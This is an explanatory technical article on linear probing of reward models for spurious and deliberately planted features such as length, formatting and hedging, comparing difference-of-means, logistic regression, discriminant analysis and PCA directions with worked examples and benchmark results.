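# Linear probing of reward models for planted and spurious features

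## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to probe one?

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number instead of text. This number, the reward, estimates how good a person would judge the answer to be. Developers use rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns a model built to continue text into a chatbot that people find helpful. Training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well, but an answer can score higher for features that have nothing to do with quality, such as length, bold type, or agreement with the user.

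Linear probing is a way to look for such preferences inside the reward model. As the model processes an answer, it computes large vectors of numbers, and a researcher can fit a simple classifier to those vectors to see whether they encode a feature such as the answer's length. Interpreting the result is harder than fitting the classifier, because the vectors can encode length even if length has no influence on the score.

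### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are trained on comparisons between answers. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which crowdworkers follow a developer's guidelines and mark which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. People find this easier than scoring each answer on its own, and they do it more consistently.

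Getting from comparisons to scores takes a statistical assumption. The most common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and makes the probability that a judge prefers one item to another depend only on the difference between their scores. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes it for a chosen answer with reward r_c and a rejected answer with reward r_r:

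P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_c − r_r), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

L = −log σ(r_c − r_r)

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, gave the open reward model FsfairX two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. Answer A is long, with bold type and several paragraphs, and mentions a made-up "autumn hormone". Answer B is short and correct. FsfairX scored A at −3.0312 and B at −3.0468. Under Bradley-Terry, this gap of 0.0156 means a 50.4% chance that a judge would prefer A. If this pair appeared in training and the annotator had marked B as better, the loss would be 0.701, slightly worse than the 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) for any pair with equal scores. If B led by two points, the loss would be 0.127. Training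 adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, which raises B's score relative to A's.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten to every score leaves it unchanged. A reward of zero therefore has no special meaning, and the minus signs on the leaf answers' scores carry no information.

To produce the score, the developer takes an existing language model and attaches a reward head, usually a single linear layer. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a vector for each one. The head takes the vector h at the last real token and returns

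r = w_r·h + b

where w_r is a vector with one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant that cancels out of every comparison. The last token is the natural place to read, because these models process text from left to right and only the final position has the whole answer behind it. The standard recipe applies the loss there and discards the outputs at all other tokens, both in training and in use, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) explains. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that recurs throughout this literature, h has 4,096 entries.

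Training usually changes both the head and the language model beneath it. In *CRISP* (2026), for example, the head starts from random weights and the loss updates both parts, so preference data shape h as well as w_r. The reward model in *OR Else* (2026) instead keeps the language model frozen and puts a small nonlinear network on top. ArmoRM's head scores 19 separate objectives and weights them according to the prompt. Neither model has a single fixed w_r, which matters for methods that use one.

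### From the score to the chatbot

The model that writes the answers goes by the name of policy. In RLHF an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy so that its answers earn more reward, with a penalty for straying from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, state the objective as the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference. This objective has an exact optimum:

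π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The formula shows why small errors in the reward can matter. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of answer A against answer B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). Lamparth and colleagues set β to 0.02 in one of their own training runs. At that value, the gap of 0.0156 on the leaf question would multiply the odds of the false answer by about 2.2. This figure is only an illustration, because real training stops short of the optimum and reward scales differ from model to model.

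Developers can also use a reward model to select answers without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so the developer keeps A over B whether A's reward is higher by 0.0156 or by ten points. Developers also use reward models to label new preference pairs for training other models, and any bias in the labels becomes part of those models' training data.

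### Activations, directions and probes

A reward model processes text through a stack of layers before the reward head, and the Skywork model has 32 of them. Each layer takes the vector at every token, computes an update, and adds it to the vector before passing it on. An activation is the vector at a given layer and token. The h that enters the reward head is one activation, and a researcher can record any of the others by running an answer through the model and saving the numbers.

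A direction is a unit vector in the same space as the activations. Projecting an activation h onto a direction v means taking the dot product v·h, which measures how far h lies along v. A linear probe is a classifier that uses only this number. To build one for answer length, a researcher collects activations from long and short answers, uses the labels to choose v, and then checks on new answers whether long ones project further along v than short ones.

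Such a probe is usually scored by its AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly drawn positive example scores above a randomly drawn negative one. Suppose three long answers project to 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and two short ones to 0.9 and −0.5. The probe orders five of the six long-short pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. A high AUC still needs to be compared with a baseline. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a study of ordinary language models, a linear probe on the prompt's last token predicted with an AUC of 0.881 whether the model's code would pass its tests. Prompt length alone, which requires no access to the model's activations, reached 0.657.

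Searching for a single direction assumes some form of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. On this view, the projection of an activation onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting the direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly (Barez, Wu et al., 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The strong form of the hypothesis, that every concept a model uses is linear, is very likely false, because several language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points around a circle, which no single direction captures. The weak form, that some concepts are linear, has a great deal of evidence behind it, but it is close to unfalsifiable because finding a concept that isn't linear doesn't contradict it.

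Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, conclude that a claim of linearity means little unless it specifies the model, the layer, the exact definition of the feature and the dataset. For example, researchers trained a small language model on records of the board game Othello and probed it for the colour of the piece on each square. Linear probes reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When a different team later relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, accuracy at the fourth layer rose to 99%. The information had been linear all along, but in terms of whose piece it was rather than its colour. Similarly, "length" in a reward model might mean characters, tokens, paragraphs or padding, and a probe for one of these need not work for another.

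### Present, readable, used

Three different statements about a feature tend to run together, and response length shows how far apart they are.

An answer's length can be measured from its text alone, without a model. Shinoda and colleagues measure length by counting characters, and bold type by counting the double asterisks that mark it.

Length is readable if a probe can recover it from the activations, as is the case in ordinary language models. *LARFT* (2026) recovered the length of a finished response from the activations at its last token, and found the signal already present in the shallow layers. *How Much is Left?* (2026) found that a linear probe can also estimate how many tokens are still to come. The paper avoids the word "plan" because its results do not show that the model uses the estimate. A reward model is initially a language model, so it probably inherits this information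 whether or not it was useful for preference training, and finding length in its activations should not be surprising.

A reward model uses length if making an answer longer, with everything else fixed, changes the score. A probe may be able to read length from h even if the model doesn't use it. A linear reward head responds to h only along w_r, so if h has 4,096 dimensions, nothing the model stores in the 4,095 dimensions orthogonal to w_r can affect the score. If length were encoded entirely in those dimensions, a probe on h could reach an AUC of 1.0 even though length had no effect on the reward.

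That argument holds only for the final vector. In earlier layers, a feature at right angles to w_r may still affect the reward, because later layers can transform it into one that lies partly along w_r. Nadaf (2026), who built the *reward-lens* software for this kind of analysis, measured how much each component of two reward models contributes along w_r, and compared this with the effect of swapping that component's activations between a preferred and a rejected answer. The contributions did not predict the effects of swapping. To show that a reward model uses a feature, a researcher therefore has to change the text or the activations and see how the reward responds. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) extends this principle to neural networks in general, where the test is to remove or change the information and check whether the later computation changes as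 expected.

A linear probe can also miss a feature that drives the reward. The model may store the feature along a curve or spread it over several directions, or the researcher may have labelled the wrong version of it. Barez and colleagues therefore list "the probe failed, so the property is absent" as a misuse of probing.

### Spurious features, learned and planted

Even a feature that changes the reward may do so for good reason, since some questions need long answers. A spurious feature predicts the reward or the preference label without making the response better. Lamparth and colleagues formally define a feature as spurious if the expected true quality of the response does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other features of the response are fixed. Length rarely fits this definition exactly, because extra words sometimes add content, and much of the difficulty in this field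 comes from features that are partly informative.

Most spurious features come from the data. A preference label records which answer won but not why. If the better answers in a dataset mostly share a detailed style or a polite tone, a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding detail and politeness on every prompt, even where neither matters. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from mathematics, where checking whether a solution is correct is hard for a reward model to learn and the amount of detail in the solution is an easier substitute. *UNMASK* (2026) ran an automated search for shortcuts over RewardBench2, a standard set of preference pairs for testing reward models. In the Focus subset, nine of the ten strongest cues were features other than particular words, mostly length and formatting, and they marked the rejected answers.

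Researchers have documented a fairly long list of biases in reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of the public rankings, and found all five sensitive to length. An older model rewards verbosity, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data against it, penalise it. The same models give lower scores to hedged answers and higher scores to answers that agree with a user who is wrong, and they score an answer differently depending on its position in a list of options. The writing style of particular language models also has a weak effect on their scores. Shinoda and colleagues list bold text, exclamation marks and the number of paragraphs among the formatting cues that can change a score.

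These findings may not hold for other reward models. Christian and colleagues had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and the rankings differed greatly, even between models from the same developer.

A planted feature is one that researchers deliberately train into a model. It might be a fixed phrase at the start of an answer, with the training data altered so that answers containing the phrase are usually the preferred ones. Researchers can then check a probe's results against a known preference, which they can't do with an off-the-shelf reward model. If a probe for some bias in an off-the-shelf model finds nothing, the bias may be absent or the probe may have missed it. If the probe succeeds, it may be reading a neighbouring feature such as detail. With a planted feature, the researchers know which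 answers contain it and how closely the training labels followed it. They can also train a second model on the same data without the planted feature. A method that finds the planted preference in both models has given a false positive in the second, and a method that finds it in neither has missed a preference known to be in the first.

Planted features are less realistic than accidental ones. A fixed phrase is a cleaner signal than any pattern crowdworkers leave in the data by accident, and it is easier for a probe to recover than a preference for length, which is correlated with detail, effort and correctness.

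## How is a direction computed from labelled activations?

A researcher who has activations from answers with and without a feature can find a direction with a short calculation. Several formulas are in common use, and they can give quite different directions on the same activations. Some estimate how the model stores the feature, and others find the direction that best separates the two groups of answers.

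### From labelled answers to a tested probe

Fein and colleagues built their length direction from grade-school maths questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, tried each question 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct solution and asked the same model for a wordier version. The short solutions average 171 words and the long ones 477, and both solutions in each pair are correct. For hedging, the researchers used a template in which one answer opens with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and the other gives the same answer directly.

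The matching matters because any property that differs between the groups on average ends up in the direction. With pairs, whatever the question contributes equally to both activations cancels in the subtraction. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) applied similar care to simple true and false statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". It sampled countries for the false statements in proportion to how often each appears in the true ones, so that a probe could not learn that sentences ending in "China" are usually true. A feature that still varies with the label after matching is a confound, and none of the formulas can remove it without further information.

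The next choice is which activation to record. In a reward model the obvious choice is h, the activation that enters the reward head, and Fein and colleagues use it. Ordinary language models have no equivalent, so Marks and Tegmark tested which activations mattered. They gave LLaMA-2 models the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding one from the same statement about Toronto, and measured how far the model's output shifted towards "TRUE". Activations at the end of the statement, including at the full stop, had a large effect. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they used the activation at the full stop in layer 15.

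Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, compared different layers and ways of summarizing activations across tokens, using probes for harassment, violence, factual errors and sentiment on a version of ChatGPT-4o. Layers about three-quarters of the way through the model worked best. Reading the last token worked substantially better than averaging the activations over all tokens or taking the maximum of each coordinate. However, if the feature is a phrase in the middle of a long answer, a last-token probe can find it only if the model has carried the information forward to the end.

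A direction is also specific to its layer. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, computed directions for 17 concepts in 29 language models and tracked each one through the block of layers in which the concept becomes easiest to separate. The average cosine similarity between the directions at the start and end of the block was 0.285, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. If the directions had differed only through estimation noise, the average would have been about 0.97. A length direction computed at layer 15 of a reward model may therefore be a poor measure of length at layer 32.

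Turning a projection into a yes-or-no answer requires a threshold. A simple choice is the midpoint between the projections of the two group averages. The AUC doesn't require a threshold because it depends only on the order of the projections.

The researcher then tests the probe on examples not used to compute the direction. Marks and Tegmark train on a random 80% of a dataset and test on the other 20%. A random split isn't always enough. Tillman and Mossing had several answers to each factual question, so they kept all the answers to a question on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a probe could have scored well by recognising the question. Choosing the best of 32 layers on the test data will also make that layer look better than it is, so researchers usually make such choices on a third set of examples, the validation set.

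### The formulas

Write μ₊ for the average activation of the examples with the feature and μ₋ for the average of those without it. The difference of means is the vector from one to the other, scaled to length one:

v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

This method involves no fitting. If the topic of an answer is unrelated to the label, it contributes roughly equally to the two averages, and subtracting one from the other removes its effect. The difference is the average shift that comes with the feature, plus sampling noise that shrinks as the number of examples grows.

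Logistic regression instead searches for the weights that best predict the labels. It models the probability that an example has the feature as p = σ(w·h + b) and chooses w and b to minimise the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where y is 1 for examples with the feature and 0 for the rest, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. The direction is w scaled to length one. A linear support vector machine, which *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses alongside logistic regression, has the same form but a different loss, one that rewards a wide gap between the groups.

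The penalty affects which direction the probe finds. With 4,096 dimensions and a few hundred examples, some plane will almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Without a penalty, the weights would then keep growing, and their direction would approach that of the separator with the widest margin. With a very strong penalty, the direction instead approaches the difference of means if the groups are of equal size. Tillman and Mossing found that a strong penalty worked best on raw activations.

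Linear discriminant analysis, which goes back to Fisher in 1936, starts from the difference of means and corrects it:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance, computed by subtracting from each activation its group's average and measuring how the remainders vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary widely for reasons unrelated to the label. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no linear classifier does better. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction in that case, given unlimited data.

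Σ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions. A common fix, called shrinkage, adds a constant to each variance on the diagonal of Σ. As the constant grows, the resulting direction gets closer to that of the difference of means.

Principal component analysis (PCA) computes a direction without labels. It finds the unit vector v that maximizes vᵀCv, the variance of the projections, where C is the covariance of all the activations. This is the direction along which the activations vary most, whether or not that variation reflects the feature being probed. The sign of v is arbitrary, so a few labels are usually still needed to decide which end means "more" of the feature. PCA can work when the examples differ in little besides the feature. For example, Marks and Tegmark's curated statements separate visibly into true and false along the top two components. Linear artificial tomography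 (LAT) is a variant that applies PCA to the differences between random pairs of activations. Another variant first subtracts the average activation of all the answers to the same question, which removes variation between questions.

### A worked case with an unrelated feature

The methods come apart even in two dimensions. Suppose a model stores a concept f, which is either +1 or −1, along (1, 0). It also stores an unrelated feature g along (0.6, 0.8), where g follows a standard normal distribution and is independent of f. Each activation is then

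h = f·(1, 0) + g·(0.6, 0.8) + noise

with a noise variance of 0.25 on each axis. In a reward model, f might be whether an answer hedges and g how technical its subject is.

The group averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), because g and the noise average out. Scaled to unit length, the difference of means is therefore (1, 0), which is exactly the direction along which the model stores the concept. Projected onto this direction, the averages are 2 apart and the variance within each group is 0.6² + 0.25 = 0.61, so the standard deviation is 0.78. For normal distributions with equal variance, the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here d = 2.56, so the AUC is 0.965.

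Discriminant analysis uses the within-class covariance matrix, which here has variances of 0.61 and 0.89 and a covariance of 0.48. Multiplying its inverse by the difference of means gives a vector proportional to (0.89, −0.48), or (0.88, −0.47) at length one. Along this direction, the class averages are now only 1.76 apart, but the standard deviation has dropped to 0.52, so d = 3.38 and the AUC is 0.991. Out of a thousand pairs of one positive and one negative example, the difference of means puts about 35 in the wrong order and discriminant analysis about 9.

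| Method | Direction | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminant analysis (also logistic regression with ample data) | (0.88, −0.47) | 0.991 |
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 0.965 |
| Top principal component, all activations | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.89 |
| Top principal component, positive examples only | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.78 |

The better classifier points about 28 degrees away from the concept. Its second weight is more than half the size of its first, although the second coordinate on its own contains no information about f because both groups average zero there. The second coordinate does contain information about g, which adds noise to the first coordinate, and the negative weight subtracts some of that noise. One unit of g moves the projection by 0.6 under the difference of means and by only 0.15 under discriminant analysis, which loses 12% of the signal from f. The direction (0.8, −0.6) would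 remove g altogether. It loses 20% of the signal and reaches an AUC of 0.988.

PCA instead errs towards the unrelated feature, g. With only the positive examples, f doesn't vary, so the top component is exactly the direction of g.

The tilt arises because the directions of f and g are not at right angles, and it occurs even when the two features are uncorrelated. If g lay along (0, 1), discriminant analysis and the difference of means would agree. A model that stores more features than it has dimensions cannot keep them all at right angles, so some overlap is probably normal. Correlation between features is a separate problem, because it shifts the group averages and so tilts the difference of means too.

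The tilt also depends on the data. Suppose we apply the probe to new answers in which g no longer varies, but another unrelated feature varies just as much along (0.6, −0.8). The difference of means still has an AUC of 0.965. The discriminant direction's AUC falls to 0.885, because the tilt that reduced interference from g increases interference from the new feature.

Something like this seems to happen in practice. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a study of Llama-2-13b-chat, trained about 1,500 probes with eight algorithms on 18 datasets and tested each probe on the other datasets. Discriminant analysis beat the difference of means on the dataset the probes were trained on but did worse on the others, where it was the clear outlier among the algorithms. The probe that generalised best used the difference of means and recovered on average 92.8% of the accuracy of probes trained directly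 on each dataset. Marks and Tegmark, who call the difference of means "mass-mean probing", apply the covariance correction only when the test data come from the same source as the training data.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met the same problem earlier, in scalp electrode recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes a case with two channels. The first records a brain signal mixed with a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first, with weights (1, −1), best recovers the brain signal. A reader who took large weights as a sign of brain activity would wrongly conclude that both channels contain the signal.

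Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the vector that describes how the signal appears in the recordings a pattern. In the heartbeat example the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else, and its weights mix the two jobs in a way that inspection can't undo. A pattern can be computed from a filter, however. For a single signal the conversion is

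a ∝ Σₓw

where w is the filter and Σₓ the covariance of all the data, both groups together. In the worked case Σₓ has variances of 1.61 and 0.89 and a covariance of 0.48. Multiplying it by the discriminant direction (0.89, −0.48) gives (1.20, 0), which points along the concept again. The conversion returns the pattern of whatever the filter extracts, so a filter that reads a confound yields the pattern of a confound. Filter and pattern coincide when the coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable, which is rare in recordings of the brain and in language models.

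In probing, logistic regression and discriminant analysis produce filters, while the difference of means estimates a pattern. The distinction matters when a researcher wants to change activations as well as read them. In the worked example, moving an activation one unit along the discriminant direction has the same effect as raising f by 1.24 and lowering g by 0.59, so the researcher would change two features but attribute the result to only one.

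Marks and Tegmark compared difference-of-means and logistic-regression directions in LLaMA-2 models. They computed the directions from statements about cities, added them to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary, and measured how far this moved the model towards labelling those statements true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labelled the false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although the two probes classified the statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55, and logistic regression did slightly better at changing true to false. The geometry explains why the two directions can have different effects, but it can't be used to predict how large the difference will be in a given model.

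A reward head is also a filter. If the language model beneath it is held fixed, the Bradley-Terry loss is the loss of a logistic regression on the difference between two activations, because the predicted probability is σ(w_r·(h_c − h_r)). The entries of w_r therefore don't show where the model stores quality, just as electrode weights don't show where the brain signal is. The dot product of w_r and a feature's pattern gives the change in reward when the final activation contains one more unit of that feature. This calculation requires the pattern, which is a good reason to use the difference of means in reward models even where another probe classifies better.

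### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of these methods. It covers 500 concepts in two chat models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. Each concept is a short description, such as "references to debugging processes and tools", that another language model wrote for a feature of a trained sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained without labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

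For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that include it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary answers as negatives. Each method learned from these 144 examples. The test set of about 72 examples also contains harder negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense. For a concept about river banks, such an answer might mention a savings bank. Unlike Fein and colleagues, Wu and colleagues score every token and then pool the scores. They describe the pooling rule as the maximum in one part of their paper and the mean in another.

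Wu and colleagues also tested steering, which adds each direction to the model's activations while it generates text. A language model judged whether the output contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and combined the three into a score from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe (logistic regression) | 0.940 | 0.098 |
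| ReFT-r1 (trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts, no activations | 0.914 | not tested |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature matched by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

Fein and colleagues justify using the difference of means by citing AxBench, where they say it was the strongest method for detecting concepts. But the top three detection scores in AxBench don't differ significantly. The difference of means scored 0.022 higher than the linear probe at layer 20 of the larger model and 0.021 lower at layer 31. The linear probe detects concepts just as well but steers less than half as well, as one would expect if its direction is a filter.

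The sparse autoencoder's result depends on how one picks the feature. Using the feature whose description supplied the concept gives an AUC of 0.695, while using the 144 labelled examples to search the whole dictionary raises it to 0.917. The automatic descriptions therefore account for much of the lower score, as Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge.

The word-count row is the most awkward for probing, because a classifier that only counts words, without using activations, reaches 0.914, within 0.03 of the best probe. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical regularities in text written by language models. In the training data, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives and Gemma wrote the negatives, so part of what any method learns may be which model wrote the answer. The harder negatives limit how much this shortcut can help on the test, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too.

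Wu and colleagues also tested the methods on rare concepts by adding 3,600 negatives, so that about 1% of the examples were positive. They measured F1, which is high only if a detector finds most of the positives and raises few false alarms. At layer 10 of the smaller model, F1 fell from 0.918 to 0.711 for the difference of means, from 0.908 to 0.675 for the linear probe, and from 0.765 to 0.281 for the sparse autoencoder. AUC doesn't depend on how common the positives are, so it can't measure this drop.

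AxBench's setting differs considerably from that of spurious features in reward models. Its concepts are mostly topics and particular kinds of word that the writer was told to include, whereas spurious features such as length and hedging describe how an answer is written. The benchmark doesn't deliberately vary a second feature together with the concept, so it provides little evidence about confounds. It also pools scores over all tokens of a chat model, while a reward head reads only the last token.

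### Comparisons since AxBench

Later work on AxBench's own data mostly preserves the ranking of the simple methods. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, clusters activations without using labels, then picks the cluster that best matches each concept. At layer 20 of the smaller Gemma model, this method reaches an AUC of 0.937. The sparse autoencoder with labelled selection scores 0.911, and the difference of means and the linear probe both score 0.946. The scores for the older methods are the published ones, so the comparison adds a method to the ranking but does not replicate the earlier results.

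On other data, either the difference of means or the trained classifiers can do better. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions from its developer and its user and probed for which one the model would follow. The best balanced accuracy at any layer was 0.81 for the difference of means, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for the covariance-corrected difference of means. The three methods gave distinct directions. In the plots, the variation left after projecting onto the difference of means runs diagonally to it, as it would in the worked case.

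*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found the reverse when the style of the text changed. It trained probes on medical facts in textbook prose and tested them on the same kind of material in other styles. The difference of means beat logistic regression on clinical notes, whose shorthand is furthest from the textbook style. The paper suggests that logistic regression had fitted the textbook style too closely. Although neither this result nor the truth-probe results come from a reward model, together they suggest a reasonable working rule of using a trained classifier for data like the training data and the difference of means for anything else.

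The low ranking of sparse autoencoders looks less certain. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic descriptions with labels derived from users' tags on Stack Exchange posts. Steering with features chosen this way scored close to a standard fine-tuning method on AxBench's scale, but below prompting. A sparse autoencoder has separate weights for reading and writing a feature, and Jørgensen and Hansen cite Haufe and colleagues in support of treating the writing weights as the feature's direction. For detection, Tillman and Mossing had already done better by using many features at once. Their logistic regression on the 1,000 most relevant features, using each feature's maximum over the tokens, generally beat a last-token probe on raw activations when training data were plentiful. However, it generalised poorly from English to other languages.

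All of these tests treat a concept as present or absent. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on four models using concepts with many values, such as animals, countries and days of the week. It extended the difference of means by taking the differences between every pair of class averages and keeping the main directions among them. For steering, a flat subspace placed at the concept's average activation worked more reliably than a single direction or a subspace through the origin, and much of the gain came from the placement rather than the choice of directions. Some biases in reward models also involve many values. An answer can appear in any of several positions in a list of options, or resemble the style of any of a dozen language models, and a single direction can capture at most one contrast among these values.

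## How do correlated features mislead a probe?

Suppose most of the hedged answers in a dataset are also long. The average hedged answer then differs from the average direct answer in both length and hedging, so the difference of means reflects both features. How much this misleads the probe depends on how often the two features occur together and how far each moves the activations.

### Two features that usually agree

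Let f be the concept a researcher wants, with values +1 and −1, and let the model store it along (1, 0). A spurious feature g, also +1 or −1, lies along (0, k), where k says how far g moves an activation compared with f. Each activation is

h = f·(1, 0) + g·(0, k) + noise

with a noise variance of 0.25 on each axis. The two directions are at right angles, so the features don't overlap, but g equals f in 90% of the training examples.

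Among the examples with f = +1, the average of g is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and among the others it is −0.8. The group averages are therefore (1, 0.8k) and (−1, −0.8k), and the difference of means points along (1, 0.8k). Leaving out the noise, an activation's projection on this direction is proportional to

f + 0.8k²·g

The spurious feature's contribution to the probe's output is proportional to k² because k scales both the feature's activation and the probe's weight on it. When k = 1, the probe still classifies an example correctly if its features disagree, but the margin is only 0.2, compared with 1.8 if they agree. When k = 2, the margins are −2.2 and 4.2, so the probe's classification matches g whenever the two features disagree.

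Held-out examples from the same source hardly reveal the problem, because the concept and the correlated feature disagree in only a tenth of them. The AUC on these examples is 0.994 for k = 1 and 0.978 for k = 2. If agreement falls to 10% in new data, the AUC drops to 0.731 for k = 1 and 0.178 for k = 2. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe usually ranks an example without the concept above one with it.

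Discriminant analysis works much better here because it gives less weight to axes that vary within each class, and the 10% of exceptions create such variation along g's axis. For k = 2, the within-class variance is 1.69 on that axis and 0.25 on the other, which changes the direction from (1, 1.6) to about (1, 0.24). The probe's output then has the correct sign even when the features disagree.

| Agreement in training | k | Method | AUC, same agreement | AUC, 10% agreement |
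|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | Difference of means | 0.994 | 0.731 |
| 90% | 1 | Discriminant analysis | 0.999 | 0.971 |
| 90% | 2 | Difference of means | 0.978 | 0.178 |
| 90% | 2 | Discriminant analysis | 0.999 | 0.940 |
| 100% | 1 | Either | 1.000 | 0.591 |
| 100% | 2 | Either | 1.000 | 0.172 |

When the two features agree on 100% of the training examples, there are no exceptions to learn from. The within-class variance is the same on both axes, so the correction has no effect and both methods return (1, k). Both score perfectly on the training distribution but fail on the new one.

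The advantage of discriminant analysis at 90% is also fragile. If the noise variance were above about 0.65, the direction found by discriminant analysis would also put disagreeing examples on the wrong side for k = 2. Shrinkage, which is hard to avoid with few examples, has the same effect as noise. In this example, adding a little over 0.4 to both variances is enough to put those examples on the wrong side.

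So neither method is safer in general. When two features overlap but are uncorrelated, only discriminant analysis tilts away from the concept. When they are correlated but at right angles, the difference of means picks up more of the spurious feature than discriminant analysis does. Features in real activations probably both overlap and correlate.

A probe can use g even when f alone is enough to classify every example correctly. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves this for features that occupy separate coordinates and classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. If a classifier uses only f, the few examples closest to its boundary fix its margin. When g predicts the correct label for those examples, moving a little weight onto g pushes them further from the boundary. The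 other examples start far enough away that this small change doesn't bring them inside the margin. The classifier with the widest margin therefore uses g. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same classifier.

### Which of two features a probe learns

If f and g agree in every training example, the labels can't show which one the researcher meant. The activations settle it. Write d_f and d_g for the average shifts in activation that the two features cause. The class averages then differ by d_f + d_g. An example with f present and g absent projects onto that direction in proportion to

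‖d_f‖² − ‖d_g‖²

The probe follows the feature that moves the activations further. This holds whether or not the two shifts are at right angles, because the cross terms cancel.

In 2026, researchers tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, using 37 text features that ranged from language and formality to lying and sycophancy. Each pair of features gave four combinations. For language and code, these were Spanish code, English prose, Spanish prose and English code. The researchers trained a classifier to tell Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on the other two combinations, where classifying by language and classifying by code would give opposite answers. They used 663 pairs with the correlation in both orientations, which made 1,326 tests. They ran each test once with a linear probe on activations averaged over the passage and once by fine-tuning the whole model.

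A single number per feature, called its feature strength, predicted most of the outcomes. As with chess ratings, the expected margin between two features is the difference between their strengths. Strengths fitted on the remaining pairs predicted the winner of a held-out pair 96.5% of the time for probes and 92.4% for fine-tuning. For probes, strength closely tracked how far a feature moved the average activation, as the formula predicts. The probe ranking was almost the same in four other language models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99.

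This ranking is a problem for anyone probing for subtle behaviour. Language and leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of letters) came near the top, while lying, sycophancy and harmfulness were among the weakest features. A probe meant to detect sycophancy will therefore probably learn almost any other feature that happens to accompany it in the data. Making the weaker feature more blatant changed which feature the probe learned in only one of 663 comparisons across all the pairs. Even when every sentence of a passage was an egregious lie, a probe still sorted the passages by their emotional tone.

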